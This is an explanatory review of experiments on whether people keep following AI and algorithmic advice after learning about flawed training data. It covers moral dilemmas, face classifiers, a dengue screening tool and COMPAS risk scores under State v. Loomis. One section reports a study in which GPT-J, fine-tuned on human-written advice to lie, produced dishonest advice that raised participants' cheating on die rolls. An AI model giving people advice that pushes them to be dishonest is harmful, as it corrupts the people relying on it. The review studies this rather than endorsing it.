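People may follow an algorithm casually in a story but think harder when a real friend needs a job. Experiments with money at stake make this less of a worry. In one, *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021), 1,572 participants could earn more by being dishonest, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project*. AI advice increased dishonesty as much as human advice did, even when participants knew it came from an AI. But they weren't told what the AI had learned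 from, so the result supports only the general point that AI advice can change moral behaviour.

The regression behind the 2022 results also assumes that advice moves people equally in three different dilemmas, but the effect looked smaller in the hiring version of Study 1 and nearly vanished in the kidney version of Study 2. With only about fifty people per verdict in each version, however, the margin of error on a single version's effect is about ±12 points, so a true effect of 11 points would often look like no effect. The kidney result may be chance, or people may be warier of an opaque algorithm when a life is at stake. The study is too small to distinguish the two.

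Schreck, Klingbell and Grüzner (2023) object in *Overtrust in Algorithms* that experiments on overtrust and algorithm aversion have mostly used specific scenarios and limited tasks, so nobody knows how far the results generalise. They also cite Hou and Jung, who found that changing how researchers describe the human and the algorithm can reverse which of them people follow. This finding raises doubts about a study in which participants have only the descriptions to go on. Schreck and colleagues planned to replace the scenarios with a game played for money, in which one player decides whether to entrust funds to another. They would count following advice against one's own intuition as overtrust.

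Later research has tested a wider range of dilemmas. *What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026) reports four studies, including one with nine dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others and one with twenty everyday conflicts. AI and human advice had similar influence in all four. The content of the advice mattered more. In the first study, advice to respect a moral rule changed decisions, while advice to do whatever produced the best outcome had little effect. In the everyday dilemmas, both altruistic and egoistic advice influenced decisions. These results support Study 1, in which people treated an unobjectionable algorithm much like an unobjectionable human. They don't bear on Study 3, because Wolff varied the dilemmas, the advice and its timing, but not the training data.

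Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl also collected their data in March 2021, about twenty months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so few of their participants had probably asked a machine for moral advice very often. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) reported in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* that 187 people found GPT-4's answers to readers' dilemmas about as useful as those of the New York Times ethics columnist. Given a direct choice, 57% preferred the AI's. People who have formed their own opinion of such systems might pay less attention to a sentence about training data, or they might pay more because they have a better idea of what training data are. Later experiments by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl confirmed that people take moral advice from ChatGPT, but did not test whether they still do after learning that its data are bad.

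### Are people zombies?

In discussing Study 2, the team writes that people "blindly follow advice" from an algorithm they know little about, but the results suggest that most participants did not. Across the four advisers who had an effect, approval raised the share choosing the friend by 11 to 21 percentage points. The largest shift, from 15% to 36%, came with the criminals-trained algorithm. If nobody did the opposite of what it advised, about four in five participants would have made the same choice whatever the algorithm advised, with 15% choosing the friend and 64% the stranger. The other 21% would have followed its advice.

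This gives the participants slightly too much credit. The 64 who chose the stranger did not have to defy the algorithm, because its approval permitted them to favour the friend but did not require it. Only the 36 who would favour the friend if allowed to could be tested. When the algorithm disapproved, 21 of those 36 (58%) gave up the idea, although with samples this small the true figure could be from 37% to 73%. The same calculation gives 47% for the impartial human, 41% for the algorithm modelled on impartial advisers and 34% for the opaque one. So a sizeable share of the people whom the advice restrained followed it, but they were about as ready to follow a human adviser.

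The other half of the title, "Humans Trust Untrustworthy AI-Advisors", has a similar problem, because the team inferred trust from influence and never asked participants about it. Studies that do ask have found wariness. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four preregistered studies by Myers and Everett, in which 2,604 participants were significantly more averse to AI moral advisers than to human ones. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, quotes a participant who said, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of those advised by the robot described following it blindly, and those who agreed with it gave reasons of their own.

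People's accounts of what influenced them are not very reliable, however, and behaviour in simulated military decisions looks less reassuring. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants had to tell enemy combatants from civilians, and they reversed their identifications when a robot disagreed with them at random. But people don't accept all advice from machines. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on human-AI teams, cites a drone-operator training scenario in which participants were more willing to take an AI's advice when it kept to ethical principles than when it disregarded them. Those participants could judge the AI by its conduct, whereas participants in Study 3 had only a description of where its judgments came from.

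## Do other experiments on training data find the same?

The closest follow-up to the studies by Krügel and colleagues found the same, but experiments on other tasks had mixed results. People lost trust in a system when they could see that half of its training examples had the wrong label, and they avoided systems with poor data when a better one was available. But most people overlooked a racial imbalance in the training examples.

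### A talking agent with good or bad data

*Humans Follow AI-Advice by (un-)trustworthy Virtual Agents in Ethical Healthcare Decisions* (Dübeler, Schütze and colleagues, 2025) compared good and bad training data within one experiment, which Krügel and colleagues never did. Participants played a visual novel, an illustrated story in which the reader makes choices, and had to settle ethical questions in healthcare. An animated agent called Floka gave them spoken advice. Depending on the version, information about the sources of its training data made Floka look trustworthy, untrustworthy or neutral.

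This information made no significant difference to how often participants took the advice. It also made no significant difference to their impressions of the agent, Floka, according to *Poster Presentation at HCI International 2025* from Bielefeld University's Medical Assistance Systems group. Participants who found Floka more likable or more intelligent did take its advice more often.

However, the finding that disclosure made no difference comes from a bachelor's thesis, and a student project could easily miss a modest drop in how much people follow the advice, even if it counted several decisions per person.

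The unchanged impressions matter more for interpreting the result. The team used the Godspeed questionnaire from robotics research, which measures how human-like, lively, likable, intelligent and safe a machine seems. If being told about the untrustworthy data had lowered participants' opinion of Floka's judgment, their ratings of its intelligence should have dropped. Since the ratings stayed much the same, participants may have missed the information, or read it and seen no connection with the quality of the advice. In either case, they didn't think they were following a bad adviser.

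Participants could also have thought Floka was clever but unprincipled. Godspeed has no scale for integrity, the quality that interested Krügel and colleagues, so a participant who distrusted the agent's morals could not have reported it. Asking participants directly whether the training data were a good basis for ethical advice would have distinguished these possibilities.

The university group says in its summary that only likability and intelligence influenced decisions, but the evidence is a correlation. Someone who already agreed with Floka would take its advice and might also find it intelligent because they agreed with it.

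### A language model that learned from dishonest advice

In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) built an algorithm that learned from bad examples, whereas Krügel and colleagues had only described one. They recruited 367 people to write advice for strangers who would roll a die in private, report the number and earn more for higher numbers. Some writers could earn £3 if a reader reported the roll honestly, and others could earn £3 if a reader reported a six, whatever the die showed.

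The team then trained one version of GPT-J, a freely available language model, on the advice encouraging honesty and another on the advice encouraging lying. Two coders removed incoherent or unclear texts, and the team randomly drew twenty of each kind from the model's output and twenty of each kind from the human writers' work. Readers who had to guess whether a person or the model wrote a text were right only half the time (401 out of 803).

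Next, 1,817 new participants rolled a die and reported the result. Reporting a one was worth £0.50 and reporting a six was worth £3, though only one participant in ten received the money. Nobody could check an individual roll, but honest reports would average 3.5, so a higher average shows that some people in the group lied.

People who received no advice reported 3.98 on average, so they lied a little without encouragement. The AI's honest advice left this almost unchanged, at 4.00, but its dishonest advice raised it to 4.59, and human writers' dishonest advice raised it to 4.58. The participants who received this advice did not know whether a person or an AI had written it. Among those who knew an AI had written their advice, the average after dishonest advice was 4.61.

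Leib and colleagues conclude that AI advice corrupts people even when they know it comes from an AI. Average reports differed by 0.02 (4.61 and 4.59) depending on whether people knew the source, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.29. The dishonest advice raised reports by 0.61, so knowing the source could have weakened its effect by up to two fifths.

In this experiment, however, transparency meant telling participants who wrote the advice. Participants who knew they had an AI adviser read that it had learned from a huge collection of English text and then from advice by other participants, who "were only instructed to write advice regarding the decision". The description left out that the writers of the dishonest advice stood to gain if readers reported a six. Participants therefore knew roughly how the team had trained the algorithm, but not what was wrong with its examples.

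Everyone who received the AI's advice read the same description of its training data. Even the groups who did not know whether their advice came from the AI or a human read it, along with an account of how the human advice was produced and a statement that each source was equally likely. The experiment therefore cannot show whether disclosing the training data changes behaviour. Testing that would have required telling only half of the people who received the AI's advice that it had learned from people who could profit from lying.

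Those readers might not have cared, because they could see that the advice was to lie and needed no information about training data to recognise it as morally bad. They also earned more by lying. Participants who had read dishonest advice rated over-reporting as more justifiable than those who had read honest advice (41 against 28 out of 100), and this difference was about the same for AI and human advisers. They may have wanted permission more than guidance, and even a disreputable adviser can give permission. The recruiter in the 2022 vignette, by contrast, had no money at stake, and her adviser's verdict might well have been right.

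### Mislabelled faces

Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, let people look at bad training data for themselves. Their 430 participants used a website called Emotion Reader, which claimed to recognise facial expressions with AI. They read that the algorithm had learned from nearly 10,000 photographs, which more than 500 people had labelled with emotions such as joy and sadness. Then they saw a sample of labelled happy and sad faces. For some participants every label was correct, while for others half of the happy faces were labelled "sad" and half of the sad faces "happy".

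Participants noticed the wrong labels, and a grinning face marked "sad" would be hard to miss. When asked how far they agreed that the classification was accurate and free of error, they averaged 6.10 out of 7 with correct labels and 1.77 when half the labels were wrong. Those who saw the bad labels also rated the training data 3.15 points less credible. The 2022 experiments did not check whether participants noticed the problem with the data.

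The bad labels lowered trust too. Chen and Sundar estimated this in two steps, from the labels to the credibility of the data and from there to trust. Each extra point of credibility went with 0.63 points more willingness to act on the system's judgment, so:

effect of bad labels on willingness = −3.15 × 0.63 ≈ −2 points on a 7-point scale

Ratings of the system's competence fell less, by about 0.7 points. Only the labels were randomly assigned, so the link between credibility and trust is a correlation. Participants also had to rate the data before they rated the system, and few people who had just called the data unreliable would then say they trusted what the system had learned from it.

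Chen and Sundar used three questionnaire items to measure willingness to act on the system, which they call "behavioral trust". Participants received no advice and had no decision to make, so the researchers could not observe whether they relied on the system.

Before answering the questions on trust, some participants also saw Emotion Reader's results for four new faces, two Black and two white. The next table shows how competent and reliable the system then seemed to people who thought its training data had low or high credibility. The scores are the study's estimates on a scale from 1 to 7.

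| What participants saw of the system's output | Low credibility | High credibility | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.37 | 5.62 | 2.25 |
| All four faces classified correctly | 4.61 | 5.75 | 1.14 |
| Both white faces right, both Black faces wrong | 3.53 | 3.66 | 0.13 |

The training data mattered half as much to people after they saw the system give four correct answers, and hardly at all after they saw it give two wrong ones. People evidently used the data as a clue to how well the system worked, and relied on it less once they had more direct evidence. But their stated willingness to act on the system's answers still depended on the data, even after they had seen the system fail on both Black faces.

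This makes the 2022 result more puzzling, because participants in those experiments had no track record to go on, and information about training data mattered most for Emotion Reader when people had no track record.

Krügel and colleagues' participants learned who had supplied the examples but, unlike Chen and Sundar's, never saw any. Chen and Sundar varied the source of the labels as well as their quality. Some participants watched a crowd worker label faces, and others labelled a few themselves. The source did not change the effect of bad labels on trust. Chen and Sundar suspect that it mattered little because the errors were so obvious. If so, people may use the source as a rough substitute for seeing the labels, and Krügel and colleagues' participants could infer little about the labels from the words "convicted criminals".

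### Racial imbalance in the examples

If nearly all the happy faces in the training data are white and nearly all the sad ones are Black, a system trained on it may use skin colour as a clue to emotion, even when every label is correct. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (Chen, Jang and Sundar, 2025) reports three experiments, with 769 participants, that tested whether people notice this.

In the first experiment in Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, participants saw training data in which the happy faces were mostly white and the sad faces mostly Black. In the second, one racial group was missing, so a participant might see only white faces in both categories. The third compared both kinds of imbalance with their reverse and with a set in which race and emotion were unrelated. It had equal numbers of Black and white participants. The researchers asked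 participants whether the system treated every racial group equally.

Most participants noticed no bias. They became suspicious mainly when the system itself made mistakes on Black faces but not on white ones. In the third experiment, Black participants were more likely than white participants to see a problem, often only when the unhappy faces were Black.

These participants saw the same sort of evidence as those shown mislabelled faces, but had to infer more from it. A wrong label is visible in a single photograph, whereas an imbalance appears only across the whole set. Participants also had to know that the system might learn from the imbalance. Someone who noticed that all the sad faces were Black, but assumed that the software looked only at mouths and eyes, could sincerely answer that it treated everyone equally. That answer therefore doesn't show whether a participant missed the imbalance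 or noticed it without realising that it could affect the system.

Nobody told participants in this study that the data were imbalanced. They missed a defect rather than disregarding a warning about it, so the finding supports Krügel and colleagues less strongly than it first appears to. People do respond when told about the composition of the data, at least when the information is favourable. In *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024), an experiment with 597 participants, those who saw signs of racial diversity in the training data or among the people who labelled the data expected the AI to be fairer and trusted it more.

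### Imbalance that shows in the advice

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) measured how people use advice from a system trained on unbalanced data. The researchers trained two versions of a disease-screening tool to distinguish colds, influenza and dengue fever. One learned from equal numbers of cases of each disease. The other learned from data in which about nine in ten cases were dengue, as might happen if a hospital collected its data during an outbreak. The unbalanced version correctly classified about 95% of its training cases but only 73% of new ones, so its developers could have truthfully reported a high accuracy. The balanced version correctly classified about 82% of new cases.

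Forty-six people used both tools, in random order, on sixty fictitious patients each. They made a diagnosis from a list of symptoms, saw the tool's diagnosis and could then change their own. They believed that a company was trying out two screening tools in Europe. The researchers did not tell them about the imbalance because users of real systems rarely know about such imbalances.

The researchers also chose the cases so that each tool was right about thirty patients and wrong about thirty. The tools therefore made the same number of mistakes, but of different kinds.

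| | Balanced data | Unbalanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the tool's correction when they were wrong and it was right | 55% | 12% |
| Kept their own answer when they were right and it was wrong | 58% | 75% |

Participants were better at resisting wrong advice from the unbalanced tool, but they also rejected nearly all of its useful corrections. Von Felten and colleagues think people detected a systematic bias and then gave up on the tool, even though it could still help them.

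Participants had another reason to reject the unbalanced tool's advice. Much of it was to diagnose dengue, which they had read was very rare, with only six locally acquired cases reported in Europe. Even someone with no opinion of the tool could reasonably doubt that diagnosis. Some of the corrections participants rejected were probably right only because the researchers' patient set had far more dengue than the background information implied. The 12% figure may therefore overstate how much people distrusted the tool.

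The tool's advice still pushed participants' diagnoses towards dengue. Its effect on the odds of choosing dengue over a cold was twice that of the balanced tool's advice. Over the sixty patients, participants also became more likely to suspect dengue before seeing the advice on each patient. The researchers added this analysis of changes over time after preregistering the study, so its result is more tentative than those in the table.

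Participants in the study were not told about the training data, so it doesn't test the effect of disclosure. It does show that people can react strongly to bad training data without knowing about them, if the data lead to odd-looking advice. In a friend-or-stranger dilemma, neither verdict looks odd. If an algorithm says hiring the friend is acceptable, people can't tell from that advice whether it learned from criminals or from morally good people.

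### Choosing among systems by data quality

In all the experiments described so far, participants who disliked the training data could only rely less on the system. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) let participants pick another system. The 330 participants judged whether skin images showed cancer, whether to approve loan applications and whether hotel reviews were genuine. For each of thirty decisions, they could answer themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. They earned money for every correct answer and learned after each decision whether it was right.

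Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Every bad system had poor training data, which represented an inability to handle new cases. A third of the bad systems still had high accuracy scores, as the unbalanced dengue tool did on its own training cases. Some participants saw no information about the systems, some saw an accuracy score for each, and one group of 30 saw both accuracy and data quality.

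That group faced the hardest version of the task, in which nine of the ten systems were bad. The accuracy scores alone narrowed the choice to four systems, and the data-quality score showed which one of the four was good.

Compared with participants who saw no information, the odds of picking a bad system were about 2.4 times lower for those who saw accuracy and about 330 times lower for those who also saw data quality. This is the clearest case of people acting on information about training data, and they did so with money at stake.

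Thirty people is a small sample, but it is enough to detect an effect this large. The bigger reservation is that the task was much easier than judging an adviser by its source. A low data-quality score meant that the data were bad, whereas readers of the 2022 vignette had to draw that conclusion themselves. Participants had also completed a tutorial on data quality, and only those who answered every question about it correctly could continue. They could then learn from the results that the system with good data was usually right, feedback that a recruiter choosing between a friend and a stranger does not get.

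The same group could tell the systems apart very well but relied too little on the best one. They handed over only 57.7% of their decisions, although they could identify a system that was right 90% of the time. Erlei and colleagues had assumed from earlier studies that people would get about 55% right on their own. Participants lost 147 coins on average by keeping so many decisions for themselves, the reward for about five correct answers.

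Participants who saw accuracy scores handed over about as many decisions as those who saw no information, but they chose better systems. So information about quality can improve decisions without making people more or less willing to use AI. An experiment with a single adviser would not show this kind of benefit.

### Defects, alternatives and measures

Only some of these experiments test whether people disregard what they know about training data, because in the others participants did not know the data was defective.

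| Study | Defect in the data | What participants learned about it | Measure | Effect of the defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dübeler and colleagues | Untrustworthy source | A description of the source | Advice taken | None detected |
| Leib and colleagues | Advice written to promote lying | Its origin, but not its purpose | Reported die rolls | More lying, but no test of disclosure |
| Chen and Sundar | Half the labels wrong | A sample of labelled faces | Questionnaire | Less trust |
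| *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* | Race linked to emotion, or a race missing | A sample of labelled faces | Questionnaire | Mostly unnoticed |
| Von Felten and colleagues | Nine in ten cases dengue | Nothing | Revised diagnoses | Far fewer corrections accepted |
| Erlei and colleagues | Poor data quality | A score for each system | Choice of system | Bad systems mostly avoided |

The type of defect seems to matter mainly because some defects take more interpretation than others. Wrong labels and low scores needed hardly any, and people responded to both. With a suspect source or a skewed sample, people have to infer what the system learned and whether that affects the advice they get. Participants in the 2022 studies and in the Floka experiment had to make that inference about moral advice, and there is no sign that they did.

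Having alternatives probably helps too. Only Erlei and colleagues let people choose their system, and their participants lost nothing by rejecting one with bad data because a better one was on the same screen. Someone who rejects Floka's advice has to answer the ethical question without help. Participants in the dengue study used two tools and could compare them, but couldn't choose which one advised them. We don't know how much an alternative helps, because no experiment gave the same data disclosure both with and without one.

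The studies disagree even when they measure the same thing. Chen and Sundar found distrust with a questionnaire, while the Floka study found no change in people's impressions. The Floka study also found no change in behaviour, and Krügel and colleagues found undiminished influence on judgments, but Erlei and colleagues found a very large response in behaviour. So the disagreement is not fully explained by people reporting distrust of bad data in questionnaires and then following the advice anyway. Researchers have yet to show people a sample of plainly bad moral verdicts, as Chen and Sundar did with mislabelled faces, and then count how many still follow an algorithm that learned from them.

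## Do warnings about a risk score's data change decisions about defendants?

In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled that judges may consider a computer-generated score of an offender's risk of reoffending only if it comes with written warnings, including one about the data behind the score. Researchers later tested these warnings on 878 people with jury experience. The warnings changed participants' estimates of how likely defendants were to reoffend, but not their bail decisions.

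### What a COMPAS score means

The tool in the Wisconsin case was COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), made by the company Northpointe. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley writes in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) that it uses an offender's criminal file and an interview to produce three scores from 1 to 10, for the risk of pretrial, general and violent reoffending. Scores up to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 or more as high, according to *Equal Confusion Fairness* (2023).

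COMPAS ranks an offender against a comparison group, so a score of 8 doesn't mean an 80% chance of reoffending. *Hiring Fairly in the Age of Algorithms* (2020) gives the example of a score of 4, which means that about 60% of the group looks riskier and 30% less risky. The score therefore depends on who is in the group. Suppose an offender's answers look riskier than those of 72% of a national sample but only 55% of offenders in Wisconsin (invented numbers). He scores 8 (high risk) against the national sample and 6 (medium risk) against the Wisconsin offenders.

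Developers of a risk score use past cases to decide how much each answer should count. They use a comparison group, which is not strictly training data, to decide how high the total ranks. Both can mislead when they come from a different population than the people being scored. Researchers check for this with a validation study, which compares local offenders' scores with what those offenders went on to do.

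COMPAS is also an older kind of system than those in most of the experiments so far. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, finds that most risk tools used worldwide seem to rely on classical statistics rather than machine learning. Unsuitable data causes much the same problem for both kinds of system.

### State v. Loomis

In 2013 Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis with five offences connected to a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a background report that included high COMPAS risk scores for Loomis on all three scales.

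That report already included a warning that risk scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender went to prison. The prosecutor still argued that the scores should help determine the sentence. The trial judge, Scott Horne, ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized". He imposed six years in prison and five years of supervision.

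Loomis appealed. He argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information and that he couldn't check the score because Northpointe treats its formula as a trade secret. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the court did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

Loomis lost his case in Wisconsin's Supreme Court. Horne had said that he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without the score, and the court accepted that he had given it little or no weight. The US Supreme Court turned down a further appeal in 2017. But the Wisconsin ruling also limited how judges can use scores, and *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) describes it as binding on all the state's lower courts. Judges may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. They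 may consider it when deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community, but it must not be the deciding factor. They must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

Any background report that includes a COMPAS score must list these limits and give five warnings.

| Warning to the judge | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Northpointe has not disclosed how it weighs factors or calculates scores | Method |
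| Scores use group data, so they identify high-risk groups and not a particular high-risk person | Interpretation |
| Some studies question whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk | Fairness of the scores |
| COMPAS compares offenders with a national sample, no one has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change | Data |
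| The Department of Corrections was meant to use COMPAS for treatment, supervision and parole, not sentencing | Purpose |

Only the warning about the national sample is a data disclosure, since the one about minority offenders describes the system's output.

The data warning is also weaker than it may sound, because it states only that nobody has checked the tool on people from Wisconsin, not that the tool works badly there. Studies elsewhere had mixed results. Bradley cites a New York study that found satisfactory accuracy and a 2007 California report that found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending there. A later California study called the tool reliable, although its general scale met the usual standard and its violence scale did not. A Wisconsin judge can't determine from the warning or these studies whether to treat a score of 8 as a 7 or a 9.

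### Doubts about the warnings

In *State v. Loomis*, the court expected the warnings to help judges assess a score's accuracy and decide how much weight to give it. Critics thought this unlikely. The Harvard Law Review's comment on the case objects that the warnings are "silent on the strength of the criticisms", so judges can't tell how far to discount a score. Most judges also lack the knowledge to work this out, and states and legal bodies that endorse the tools press judges to use them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues more generally that the court was right to worry about COMPAS but wrong to think that judges' discretion would solve the problem.

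The law professor Christopher Slobogin praised the ruling for discussing such tools in detail. But he told ProPublica, a news organisation that had investigated COMPAS, that a high score would still make prison more likely, all else being equal.

### The warnings and bail decisions

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, tested the court's solution in an experiment with 878 US laypeople who had jury experience. The participants considered fifty past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. They estimated how likely each defendant was to reoffend, said how confident they were, and decided whether to grant bail.

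The researchers then changed the procedure in several ways to see whether the warnings would work better. The results in this table come from Max Planck Law's *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*.

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| The court's warnings | Risk estimates and confidence changed, but bail decisions did not |
| The warnings in plain language | Essentially the same |
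| Plain language, plus a statement that the machine's accuracy is low | Essentially the same |
| The court's warnings, with no decision before seeing the machine's prediction | Bail decisions still unaffected |
| More defendants who had committed violent crimes | Same, with predictions of either general or violent crime |
| Feedback on outcomes and pay for correct answers | A small, weakly significant effect |
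| Feedback, pay and strong graphic warnings | A significant effect, with people less likely to follow the advice |

The warnings also failed to make participants any better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend.

The unsuccessful versions help narrow down the reasons. Plain language did no better, so legal jargon wasn't the obstacle. Telling participants that the machine was often wrong wasn't enough either. That partly answers the Harvard Law Review's complaint that the court had left out how serious the problems were, but overall accuracy is weak evidence of how the tool performs in Wisconsin or on minority defendants. A desire to stick to their first answer doesn't seem to explain participants' behavior either. They normally made a decision before they saw the machine's prediction, but their decisions were just as unresponsive when they saw it from the start.

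The warnings had no clear effect on decisions until participants got feedback, pay and graphic warnings, and then the effect was harmful. These participants were less likely to follow the machine, especially when its advice was closer to the truth. A useful warning would have made people resist bad advice and accept good advice.

One possible explanation is that strong warnings make people suspicious of extreme predictions. If a tool works reasonably well, it is right more often when it gives a defendant a 90% risk than when it gives him a 55% risk. People who moderated only the extreme predictions would be discounting the tool where it was most accurate. This is only a guess, but a general warning could easily do harm in this way. Nobody told the participants which predictions were bad, so they had to choose for themselves.

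### Was there much influence to remove?

Bail decisions may also not have changed because the machine hadn't influenced them much, as an earlier study suggests. In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) also gave laypeople fifty cases, taken from Broward County, Florida. Participants predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years, saw a computer's prediction, and then answered again. They knew that the computer's predictions were correct for 68% of defendants.

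The program had only a small effect, mostly by making people more inclined to predict that a defendant would not reoffend. Telling participants after each case whether the defendant had reoffended didn't make them follow the program more, and neither did paying them for correct predictions. They followed it more only when the researchers paid them to follow it.

If advice changes few decisions, even a warning that halves its influence will have little visible effect. In the experiment on the algorithm modelled on convicted criminals, by contrast, the advice had plenty of influence that a disclosure could reduce. But in the 2021 study, feedback, pay and graphic warnings together made people follow the machine less, so its influence on their decisions can't have been zero.

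### A disclaimer about minority offenders

Another experiment used real COMPAS scores and a one-sentence disclaimer adapted from the Loomis warnings. The researchers recruited 225 US workers on Mechanical Turk and divided them into three groups of 75. All of them read the same 40 profiles of Black and white defendants from Broward County, rated each defendant's risk and predicted whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years. One group saw only the profiles. The second also saw each defendant's COMPAS score, and the third saw the score with the disclaimer, which said that some studies had questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately classified minority offenders as higher risk. Everyone earned $1, plus a $2 bonus if more than 65% of their predictions were right.

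| What participants saw | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Profile only | 54.2% |
| Profile and score | 51.0% |
| Profile, score and disclaimer | 53.5% |

Neither the score nor the disclaimer made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. When the researchers asked participants how they had used the scores, nobody mentioned the disclaimer. Some had ignored the scores, some had relied on them heavily, and others had used them as a starting point or to check their own view.

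Accuracy was about the same with and without the score, so we can't infer from it how closely participants followed the score or whether the disclaimer made them follow it less. The disclaimer also gave them no information about the data behind COMPAS, so this experiment is less informative about data disclosures than the study by Engel and Grgić-Hlača.

The same researchers ran a second experiment to see whether a score acts as an anchor, a number that pulls people's estimates towards it. One group of participants saw each defendant's COMPAS score lowered by 3, and another group saw it raised by 3, with the altered scores kept between 0 and 10. Participants then gave their own risk scores to the same 40 defendants.

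Participants who saw the lowered scores gave an average score of 3.88, and those who saw the raised scores gave 5.96, a difference of 2.08 points that is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001). The two sets of displayed scores were at most 6 points apart, so participants' own scores moved by at least a third of that gap (57% by the researchers' index of anchoring). A faulty score can evidently influence people a good deal even if showing them the real one doesn't improve their accuracy. But nobody in this second experiment was assigned to read a disclaimer, so it can't show whether a warning would have reduced that influence.

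In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021), however, laypeople who predicted re-arrests did not anchor on the tool's predictions. They assessed most cases in under ten seconds, which leaves little time to think about what a warning implies for a particular defendant.

### How an estimate can move without the decision

Anyone who decides about bail has to turn an estimate of risk into a yes or a no. For example, a participant might refuse bail whenever she thinks the chance of reoffending is at least 40%. A threshold below 50% is realistic, since participants in the study of re-arrests often predicted that someone would be re-arrested while putting the likelihood well below 50%.

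Suppose also that she normally moves halfway from her own estimate to the machine's, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. After reading the warnings she moves only 30% of the way. For a defendant she would put at 50% and the machine puts at 80%, her estimate is:

without the warnings: 50 + 0.5 × (80 − 50) = 65%

with the warnings: 50 + 0.3 × (80 − 50) = 59%

Here are the results for four defendants, again with invented numbers.

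| Her own estimate | Machine's estimate | Final estimate without warnings | Final estimate with warnings | Bail decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 25% | 23% | Granted either way |
| 50% | 80% | 65% | 59% | Refused either way |
| 60% | 30% | 45% | 51% | Refused either way |
| 30% | 60% | 45% | 39% | Refused without warnings, granted with them |

The warnings changed every estimate but only one decision, because only one defendant's estimate was close enough to 40% to cross it. If her estimates were spread evenly between 0% and 100% and the warnings lowered all of them by 6 points, about 6% of her decisions would change, or 3 of the fifty cases. An experiment could therefore miss the change in decisions even if it easily detected the change in estimates.

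Some changes can also cancel out. If she would put a defendant at 50% and the machine says 20%, she ends up at 35% without the warnings and grants bail, but at 41% with them and refuses it. The decision about the last defendant in the table changes in the opposite direction, so the number of people who get bail stays the same even though two decisions have changed.

Krügel and colleagues also found stronger evidence that the opaque algorithm affected scores than that it affected decisions. So warnings could change a few close decisions and still be consistent with Engel and Grgić-Hlača's result.

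A warning that makes a judge doubt a score doesn't help the defendant if the judge still refuses bail. But judges can do more than grant or refuse it. Under the Loomis ruling, for example, they may use scores to help set reporting requirements, drug tests or electronic monitoring. A judge who has become less sure of a score might choose lighter conditions, which a study of yes-or-no bail decisions would not show.

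### When it is reasonable to keep following the score

A participant who lowers her estimate from 65% to 59% and still refuses bail has taken the warnings into account and found that they don't change what she should do. So Engel and Grgić-Hlača's finding that estimates changed but decisions didn't is roughly what one would expect from sensible people who learned that a useful tool had some flaws.

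How useful a flawed score is depends on how well people judge without it. In the disclaimer experiment, COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, while participants who saw only the profiles were right 54.2% of the time. Even if COMPAS had been 10 percentage points less accurate, participants would have done slightly better by following it than by relying on the profiles alone.

The same was true of the program in the 2019 study. It predicted that 18 of the 50 defendants would reoffend, when 24 did. Three quarters of its mistakes were about defendants who reoffended after it predicted they would not. This works out to 9 mistakes of that kind and 3 of the other, so it was right about 38 defendants. Predicting that no defendant would reoffend would have been right about only 26.

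Judges have a smaller margin for error than laypeople when they rely on the machine. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues describe it as only slightly more accurate than real judges on average. If so, a small loss of accuracy in a new population would erase its advantage. The missing validation study for Wisconsin therefore matters more to a judge than to a layperson, even though both would read the same sentence about it.

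How errors differ by race matters as well as average accuracy. ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate it did white defendants, and more often wrongly rated white defendants as low risk. Northpointe disputes the analysis. Someone who accepted these findings should be more sceptical of high scores for Black defendants and of low scores for white ones, rather than discount all scores equally. The court's wording supports only the first of these adjustments, because it doesn't mention the errors in white defendants' favour.

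The limits on what a risk score may be used for apply no matter how accurate the score is. A judge may not use COMPAS to lengthen a prison sentence, even if it predicts reoffending perfectly, because a sentence also has to reflect what the offender deserves. The bail experiments can't show whether judges obey this rule. Bail depends largely on risk, so a risk score is much more relevant to bail than to the length of a sentence.

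### From jurors to judges

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues defend testing laypeople instead of judges. They worried that differences in how much judges had used risk tools and how readily they jail people would distort the results. But random assignment would balance these differences between groups if enough judges took part. The stronger argument for testing laypeople is that hundreds of them are much easier to recruit.

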